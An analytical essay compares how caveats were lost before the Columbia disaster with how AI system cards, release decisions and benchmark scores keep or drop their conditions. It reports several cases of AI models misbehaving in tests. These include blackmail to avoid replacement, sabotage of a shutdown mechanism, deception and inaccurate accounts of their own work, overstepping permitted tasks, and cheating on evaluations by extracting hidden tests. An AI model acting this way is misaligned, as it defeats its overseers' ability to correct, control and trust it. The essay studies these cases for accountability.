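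Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017) studied something closer to a real decision in *Does a Presentation's Medium Affect Its Message?* Volunteers presented a business case to other volunteers playing company executives, using PowerPoint, Prezi (a program that moves around one large canvas) or no visual aids. The executives rated PowerPoint about the same as speech alone, and Prezi above both. They remembered and understood the case equally well in all three conditions, though there was some evidence that their conclusions differed between formats.

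None of these experiments gave people an analysis with a decisive caveat and checked whether they acted on the caveat. A useful experiment would present the same foam analysis to managers as slides, as a four-page memo and as a spoken summary, and record how many asked for photographs of the wing. Until someone does this, the claim that prose would have changed NASA's decision rests on judgement.

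### Condensing without slides

Several of the caveats lost at NASA were lost without a slide. The engineers cut the team's briefing to 40 minutes to fit the schedule, and it then shrank to a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team. In a passage that Tufte quotes, the Board wrote that the uncertainties dropped out when Don McCormack turned the briefing into a short talk. This is a little too strong. McCormack did mention uncertainty, but he didn't tell his listeners that nobody had checked Crater on anything near this size.

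An earlier foam strike disappeared from the reviews more completely. In October 2002, on STS-112, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. According to the Board, managers at the review before the next flight restated earlier assessments of foam loss and asked no new questions. At the review before *Columbia*'s last flight, nobody mentioned the strike. When Linda Ham looked up the reasoning during that flight, she called it "lousy" in an e-mail. Managers had carried the conclusion from one review to the next without the argument for it, so nobody had noticed how weak the argument was.

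Medical researchers have tested this kind of loss directly. Boutron, Altman, Hopewell and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial called SPIIN, published as *Impact of Spin in the Interpretation of Results of Abstracts in the Field of Cancer*. They took abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on the main measure, but whose wording made the treatment sound promising. Half of 300 clinicians read an original abstract and half read a version without the slant. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the slanted abstracts rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

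That is a modest effect, and the confidence interval nearly includes zero. But the readers were specialists reading the kind of prose they read every week. They weren't completely misled, since clinicians who read the slanted abstracts rated the trials as less rigorous and were more interested in seeing the full article.

Shinohara and colleagues (2017) tried something similar with 622 Japanese primary care physicians, in *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians*, and found almost no difference in the rated benefit (0.07 points). The versions differed only in their conclusions, and every abstract gave the result for the main measure. The overstatement may have had so little effect because the physicians could see the number that contradicted it. The trials differ in other ways as well, including the readers' specialties, so this explanation is a guess. It is an encouraging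 one, since any author can put the result next to the claim.

The next step down the chain is the press release. *The Association between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths, Boivin and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 releases on health research from 20 leading British universities, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories about them. The table shows how often each kind of exaggeration appeared in the releases, and how often it appeared in the news when the release had exaggerated and when it had not.

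| Kind of exaggeration | Releases with it | News, when the release had it | News, when the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The press offices belonged to the universities that did the research, and scientists often approve a release before it goes out. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the press releases. But the study was observational, and a scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter.

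Some of the same researchers later ran a randomised trial, *Claims of Causality in Health News* (Adams and colleagues, 2019), in which they added explicit warnings about cause and effect to some of 312 press releases. Even when a release actually carried the warning, only about a fifth of the news stories repeated it, and when it didn't, almost none included one.

People sometimes leave out caveats because they fear losing readers' trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust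 in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This gives some support for writing "640 times" instead of "significantly outside". However, the experiments mainly measured trust, not whether people act sensibly on a range.

Language models now write some summaries, and these can lose caveats too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models claimed more than the originals. A model might turn "the treatment worked in these patients" into "the treatment works", which changes the tense and drops the limit to the patients studied. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly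 five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more. The newer models in the study also tended to do worse than the older ones. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the percentages may no longer hold. The study still shows that a fluent paragraph can lose a condition just as a bullet point can, and that a reader who sees only the paragraph cannot tell the condition is missing.

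### What a long prose report would escape

A long report would avoid the problems that come from the slide itself. It has room for a result, its error and the reason to doubt it in the same paragraph, connected by words such as "unless". A signed report also leaves a record that a sceptical reader can go back to. The Columbia board, the seven members of the Task Group and NASA's own engineers all agree that NASA had too few such reports.

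A short report can keep most of its caveats. In the discussion on Tufte's website, Robert Simmon offered a September 2005 forecast for Hurricane Rita as a model. In a few hundred words, the forecaster put the storm's winds at 120 knots, added that satellite estimates suggested nearly 140, and said he would wait for a reconnaissance plane before going higher. Readers got the official number, the evidence against it and the observation that would settle it. Rita's winds reached about 155 knots within a day. Another contributor, the biochemist Athel Cornish-Bowden, complained that the forecast was all in capitals and full of unexplained acronyms, but agreed that it was honest about uncertainty. He also warned against idealising short prose, because leading journals often make authors cut the details that would let others check an experiment.

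Writing in prose would not stop authors from dismissing a caveat they don't believe. The engineers who expected the foam to be harmless could have explained away Crater's prediction just as easily in paragraphs. The clinicians in the SPIIN trial and the reporters who received the press releases were reading prose. A prose report also needs a title and a summary, which people repeat in meetings, so the caveat has to appear there too.

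Entries in a long safety record can go unchecked for years, a danger that slides don't have. NASA kept a list of components whose failure could threaten the shuttle, and the Board counted 5,396 hazards on it, 4,222 of them classed as critical. For 3,233 of the critical hazards, NASA had issued waivers that let it keep flying with parts it could not redesign. More than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The heat shield was on the list, and a formal hazard report already covered debris strikes. The Board judged that report useless as a guide to decisions, yet nobody in the shuttle programme had challenged it at the review that followed the October 2002 strike.

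On this evidence, slides probably made the warning about Crater easier to miss, but most of the information that never reached NASA's managers was lost in e-mails, conversations and old files. A full report would have helped someone who already doubted the summary and wanted to check it, but *Columbia*'s managers thought they had no reason to.

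## Who reads system cards, and does any release decision rest on them?

AI developers already write the kind of long prose report that NASA's critics asked for. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) put the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 120 pages. Anthropic's cards have since grown. The contents list runs to page 245 in the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) and to page 210 in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic published its longest card between those two.

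| Anthropic card | Date | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 245 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | at least 210 |

The September card covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks many requests about biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer of them and is available only to vetted users.

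| Part of the September 2026 card | Pages | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive summary | 4 | Main findings |
| Introduction | 3 | Training, usage rules, outside testers |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, a model acting against its overseers |
| Hacking | 14 | Skill at attacks, and the filters meant to prevent misuse |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Refusals, child safety, mental health, political bias |
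| Agents | 13 | Misuse when the model operates a computer, and hidden instructions in what it reads |
| Alignment | 49 | Whether the model deceives people, breaks rules or evades monitoring |
| Model welfare | 27 | How the model describes its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and so on |
| Appendix | at least 5 | Interview questions and other details |

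Tests for danger and misbehaviour fill about 125 of the document's pages, three times as many as the capability scores. The summary takes up about 2 percent of the document. In April the summary was a single page and included no individual test results.

Other developers emphasise different things. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared documents from five leading developers. They thought OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety tests and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole. Google's Gemini 3 card was detailed on training data and design as well as safety. OpenAI now publishes its cards as web pages, so page counts don't help much with them.

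Even a 210-page card doesn't contain its whole argument. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models and come out less often. In the September card, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be low "but still not negligible", and refers readers to the August risk report for the reasons. It also says that once a model has passed a capability threshold and the matching safeguards are in place, the company may spend less time discussing whether the model passed. Both practices avoid repetition, but NASA's managers also carried a conclusion about foam from one review to the next without the argument for it. Anthropic at least links to a redacted version of the argument.

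### From a test to a headline

A finding can go from the test to the body of the card, the card's summary, the launch post and a news report before most people hear of it. At each step, someone decides what to keep and how to word it.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the September pair. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" in the body of the models' *System Card* (2026) but "low" in the executive summary. It corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after publication.

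In the launch post's three sentences on alignment, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour "low" and similar to that of an earlier model, and referred readers to the card for the rest. That "low" came from an automated assessment of the model's behaviour. The rating in the card was for the risk of a catastrophe, which also depends on how people use the model and what safeguards surround it. A reader who saw both could easily take them for the same measurement.

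In the September card, Anthropic raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in its hacking tests had made the company less certain. The June summary had also said "low" for its first two weeks, by mistake. Anyone who read it then and later read the September summary would have seen "low" both times and concluded that the rating had not changed.

The June mistake was on the side of caution and probably did little harm. But it shows that a summary can contradict the body even when one company publishes both in a single file. Nobody outside the company checks the summary against the body before it comes out.

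### What the readers want

Customers mostly want to know whether a model will do their work and at what price, so a launch post or product page serves them better than a card. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* has a table comparing the model's scores with those of other models, and the notes under it refer readers to the card for the test methods. But cards also contain some information useful to customers. In the September card, Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's filters will continue to block some harmless requests about security, which matters to anyone who writes security software.

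Hospitals, schools and public agencies also buy AI products, and Mamirov and colleagues argue that these buyers lack a clear view of a model's risks and of what changes between versions. A hospital needs to know how often a model invents medical facts, and has less use for a chapter on whether the model could help design a virus.

Researchers want enough detail to check a result and compare it with others. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, said the people who need this information are "a minority in the world" who are trying to follow the technology closely enough to head off serious harm. Even they struggle to compare cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers often test different things, so two cards may have no result in common.

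Some outsiders read the cards closely and publish what they find. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote that a card contains many things that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as expected, and that he tried to skip those. This is a sensible way to read a long document that comes out every few weeks, but it means that a caveat repeated from the previous card gets less attention each time, even if it matters more because the model has become more dangerous.

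Regulators want statements they can hold a company to. British lawmakers pressed Google in 2025 when its card for Gemini 2.5 was late, because Google had publicly promised such documents, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Reporters want a finding that makes a story. Investors presumably care about anything that could delay a product or bring a lawsuit, and may learn of it from reporters.

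The readers of a system card make different decisions. NASA's managers had one question, which a single slide title could have answered, but no single title could answer the questions of a hospital, a virologist and a regulator. A card's summary could still name the decision that each finding bears on, but in the September card the summary comes after the chapters.

### When a card becomes an official statement

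Until recently, publishing a system card was voluntary. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report before or when they release a new one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. They may do this in a system card.

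SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The Debris Assessment Team would probably have qualified for that exception. The ban could deter a developer from hiding a result, but it does little about an honest conclusion that rests on a weak test.

Developers may sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks send the EU's AI Office a model report before the model goes on the market. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement comes close to making developers write down the decisive caveat. The public normally doesn't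 see the full report, though signatories must publish a summary if that is necessary for dealing with the risks.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic describes how it meets such duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and the September card lists the California law and the EU Code among the regimes it covers.

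Legal duties make it harder to leave out a finding, but they also give lawyers a reason to add warnings. If a developer attaches a caveat to everything to protect itself against making a misleading statement, a caveat that would reverse a conclusion looks like all the others. NASA's list of 4,222 critical hazards had much the same weakness.

### The document behind the decision

The main weakness in comparing a system card with the Columbia slide is that the card usually comes out after the company has decided to release the model. The Boeing engineers gave their briefing eight days before re-entry, while NASA managers could still have asked for photographs of the shuttle. Anthropic publishes a system card "alongside each model release" and includes its deployment decisions in it, so a reader who finds a serious flaw on the day of publication is too late to affect the launch.

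A better match for the Columbia slides is whatever the people who approved the release read or heard beforehand. Anthropic says in general terms that its staff test several versions of a model during training, then make a final judgement from the version they intend to release and the trend leading up to it. Outside testers also contribute to the launch decision. This account doesn't show how the staff presented the results to managers, which doubts they mentioned, or whether anyone asked a technical question. At NASA, those details came out only through an official inquiry with access to e-mails and witnesses.

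The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes part of how Anthropic decided to use the model internally. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours for an internal alignment review before letting its staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to make sure that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. The card has two pages on the review's setup, findings and limitations, and Anthropic admits in it that it found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally.

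That was a decision under time pressure, on limited tests, about a system that would soon be running. It looks much more like the Columbia briefing than the card does. The card is closer to a report written after the flight, except that the developer writes it and chooses what to include.

Still, a card can influence later decisions. Anthropic planned to use the findings on Mythos Preview to guide the release of its next models. A developer can also tighten filters or withdraw a model after launch, whereas nobody could call *Columbia* back once it had begun re-entry. (A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back either.)

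Outside readers can also use a card to dispute a judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepted most of Anthropic's conclusions about the model it released in November 2026, but rejected its judgement that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic treats a lasting doubling of its research pace because of AI as a sign that a model has crossed that threshold. Days earlier METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate was for a different internal model, though thezvi thought the two were reasonably close. He could make this argument in public only because Anthropic had published its judgement, and by then the model was already out.

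### Bad results that changed a release

Internal test results do sometimes stop or limit a release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. It gave a small number of partners access for defensive use. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risk, did not require this restriction. Anthropic therefore made its most important decision about the model outside the policy's formal thresholds, and its assessment under the policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

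In August 2026, after internal tests of its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In response, it expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By September OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company would limit the release. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that models must pass before its own staff can use them.

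Uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to slow the work down, whereas at NASA, uncertainty about how badly Columbia was damaged had counted against the request for pictures.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

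The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes progress on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was hard to balance keeping a model within its limits with having it push through obstacles. This persistence may have made the model more useful but also less likely to stop and ask.

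OpenAI gave up a launch scheduled for the following month, which is good evidence that a poor safety result can outweigh a commercial plan. Outsiders know about the decision largely from Jain's remarks to one newspaper. Rai, Mint and Digital Trends give neither a test score nor the score that would have been good enough. Jain also said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models that go to users, which leaves open what it allows for models used only inside the company. SB 53 covers part of this gap by requiring the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

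The missing numbers matter more with the next release. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's overview, as thezvi quotes it, describes both as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds related to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models may have a much milder form of it, or OpenAI may have measured something else. With scores for all three releases and the level OpenAI required, a reader could tell whether the models had improved or the requirement had changed.

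All these cases also come from companies that chose to talk about them, and caution makes a company look good. Outsiders have a much harder time finding bad results that changed nothing, so the cases show that tests can stop a release but not how often they do.

### Does openness get punished?

In one test that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, testers put the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to the company's e-mails. The e-mails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. It frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

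Headlines said that the model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". They left out that the testers had built the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone. Unlike the caveat missing at NASA, which would have made the news worse, this one would have made it better. Goldman found that Anthropic received a lot of abuse on social media, partly over another test, in which the model reported unethical use to the authorities. Some critics argued that such results would make users distrust the model and the company.

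Goldman worried that the backlash would teach other companies to keep quiet. The worry is reasonable, but her examples came before the coverage of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so fear of that coverage can't explain them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card only weeks later, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a "frontier" model.

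Anthropic kept publishing awkward findings after it was criticized. In the September 2026 card, it reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside partner's test environment to read files it should not have reached. It rates the incident low in severity and includes it "for transparency". Withholding such findings also has risks, because outsiders run their own tests. Shortly after OpenAI opened a web page on its safety tests in May 2025, Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI abilities, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

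None of this shows what companies decided to leave out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, risks and effects on society. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop comes from changes to the index, which used new criteria in 2025 and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half of the 13. New members can't explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31 or Mistral's from 55 to 18, though the new criteria may have contributed.

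The 2025 scores also ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and less on industry-wide incentives. If that is right, bad headlines probably don't determine disclosure either, because every company faces the same press.

Another ranking from the same month gives a very different picture of xAI. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models on 23 topics, with nearly half the points for safety. xAI scored about 80 percent, among the best. Their scoring gives credit for material on subjects where xAI is strong, such as refusals and resistance to attack. The Stanford index also covers subjects such as environmental impact, on which xAI and most other companies disclosed nothing. The two groups may also have looked at different xAI models.

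Both rankings reward disclosure rather than sound or well-explained conclusions. The automated scheme gives a topic full marks when the text about it is substantive, specific and actionable, so a page of precise figures from an irrelevant test could qualify.

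## Do headline capability scores hide the conditions they depend on?

People repeat capability scores more than anything else in a model release, since a percentage fits in a headline more easily than a test method. But every score depends on choices made before the test, such as which harness to use and what counts as success. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good case for checking where those choices are reported, because the organisation behind one of the tests published its own results the same day.

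### Following one score

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

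OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states near the top that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Soon after, it quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The score tables, which have 40 rows, come after long passages on office work, coding, science, hacking and alignment. The last table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9 percent for Astra, 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

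A small "1" beside Astra's score points to the first of 17 footnotes, where OpenAI explains that it ran Astra with its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". OpenAI doesn't name the settings there or mention that the other two scores came from a different harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's standard harness, but that number appears nowhere in the post.

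*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the evaluator, ARC Prize, gives both scores and both harnesses in its first sentence. But its second summary point gives the 96 percent result without the harness, and the page mentions only further down that Astra achieved it with OpenAI's context tools. Kamradt's quotation in the launch post also leaves out the harness.

Reporters differed in how much of this they passed on. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower score first. The programmer Simon Willison led with 99.9 but gave the harness and the 62.7 in the same sentence. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* repeated the 96 percent as "third-party verification of a genuine jump". TNW later corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admitting it had printed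 99.9 against 7.8 without the caveat.

### Which comparison is fair?

The two harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises old material when the conversation gets long.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context tools |
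| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (an estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's table compares Astra with the provider's tools to Sol on the standard harness, which makes Astra look about thirteen times as good. In a fairer comparison, with both models on the same setup, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness and about three times as high with the provider's tools. Both are very large gains.

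The 30 percent estimate comes from Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who posted it on the forum Hacker News in kibae's thread *GPT-6 Astra*. He called the objection "a fair ding" and said OpenAI had no score for Sol on the same harness. He also thought the post's footnotes covered the point. Another commenter quoted the estimate as a line from the post. If it was there, OpenAI has since removed it.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which Sanders co-wrote, OpenAI had already explained why it preferred its own harness. Sol's 7.8 percent had puzzled its staff, so they looked at the attempts. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. ChatGPT and Codex,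 OpenAI's coding tool, use different settings. When OpenAI turned those on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced a sixth as much output.

This is a good argument, and ARC Prize accepted enough of it to start publishing both results. It kept the standard harness because it wants every model to face the same interface and thinks a truly general AI should be able to cope with that interface. Someone choosing a product would mostly care about the second column of the table, while someone ranking models would care about the first.

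"Saturates" describes only the second column. With OpenAI's tools, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at all six levels of reasoning effort, including none, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, well below the maximum. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. If so, reaching the top of the scale depends at least as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

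The Decoder had also mixed conditions in July, when it compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 and reported that Sol had won. It did explain that OpenAI had used its own setup, but the 38.3 also came from the public games, which are easier. Sanders's estimate for the private games would put the two models about level, with only Sol using its maker's preferred settings.

"Human parity" also depends on conditions. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public set, because the score also penalises extra moves. The baseline for each level includes only the people who finished it. Beating that baseline on 96 percent of levels is therefore a stronger result than beating the average tester, which suggests that not every missing condition flattered Astra.

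The Boeing slide made a danger look smaller than it might have been, whereas a reader who believes the 99.9 percent score will, if anything, overestimate what Astra can do. The score with the provider's tools is arguably the better one for judging risk, since real users will have those tools. The headline is more likely to mislead a customer or an investor than someone assessing risk.

### A time horizon that nobody should quote

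By contrast, METR stated the condition before the number when it reported its result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol on its software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

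The estimate then depended on what to do with those attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Throw them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make it look weaker than it is. That rule also relies on METR catching the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, much as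 the foam was far outside Crater's validated range.

METR explained the cheating problem before it gave any numbers, and wrote that it did not consider any of the numbers "a robust measurement". It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, so that judgment rests on the long-term trend and other test scores, which came from OpenAI.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also kept the caveat, putting it in the headline and comparing the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 once they put on boots. A warning is evidently easy for a reporter to keep when it comes first and has a vivid example. It probably also helped that cheating is a more interesting story than a harness.

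OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks after METR's post, opens with the "six most important things to know". None of them mentions METR or its time horizon, so someone who read only those points would not learn that an outside tester had been unable to measure the model's ability because of how it behaved. Leaving out the time horizon is defensible because METR itself disowns the number, and OpenAI's first point does say that GPT-5.6 tends more than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended.

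METR's openness also had a limit, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions or tone. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR disclosed all this in a note at the top of the post.

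### Partial credit and finished work

The headline score on OSWorld 2.0 depends on the marking rule. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, describes 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an e-mail that arrives midway and changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits.

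Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to add them up. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas. If $s_i$ is the share of the marks that a model earns on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ is 1 if the model earned every mark on the task and 0 otherwise. A model that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96 percent and a binary score of zero.

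XLANG Lab treats the binary score as the main one. In June its best result came from Claude Opus 4.8, which finished 20.6 percent of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 percent, and the lab put both numbers in the same sentence. In September OpenAI wrote in the text of its launch post that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, without saying which kind of score it was. OpenAI included "offline set, partial score" in the label of the table row and explained in a footnote that the offline set leaves out tasks that need the internet. *RSIAgent* reports that this set contains 82 of the 108 tasks.

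The closest comparison is between 54.8 and 72.6, though these scores come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI did not publish a binary score for Astra in the post. A reader who remembered 20.6 percent from June and then saw 72.6 percent in September could easily think that models had become more than three times as good at finishing office work.

Another agent's scores give one hint of how big the gap might be. The software company Steel keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark. It lists an agent from a firm called Simular with a partial score of 73.0 percent, almost the same as Astra's, and a binary score of 28.25 percent. Simular reported both scores itself and helped write the benchmark. Astra is a different system, so it may finish many more tasks than that, or fewer.

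XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because a pass-or-fail mark gives the same zero to a model that did nothing and to one that missed the last check. Steel's *OSWorld 2.0* ranks models by partial score because binary scores are so low that they hardly separate one system from another, and because OpenAI had reported GPT-5.6 that way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead charts the binary score, with the partial one alongside. OpenAI's post doesn't explain its choice of measure but uses the same one for Astra and Sol, so that comparison at least is sound. Steel lists a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same kind of score on the same offline set.

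A buyer can't tell from a partial score whether an expense claim was submitted correctly. XLANG Lab found that on the longest tasks the completion rate falls towards zero while partial scores stay high, so the two numbers differ most on the kind of work people would most like to hand over.

OpenAI was more careful about Anthropic's test conditions than its own. It left the OSWorld cell for Claude Fable 5.1 blank and noted that its scores for Claude models do not use the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card. A customer comparing the two companies' documents would need that warning.

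### Results that outsiders can't repeat

A reader who finds the condition behind a score still has to take the number on trust unless someone else can run the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card for the two Claude models. Some results depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on configurations that the public can't buy access to. When Simula published the analysis, outsiders couldn't have rerun any of the tests, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with an American export-control order.

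The CAISS researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and found the same reproducibility problems across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than the other two companies about how its models compared with competitors' models and about *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and may score too high as a result. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some of the details about contamination that it used to include.

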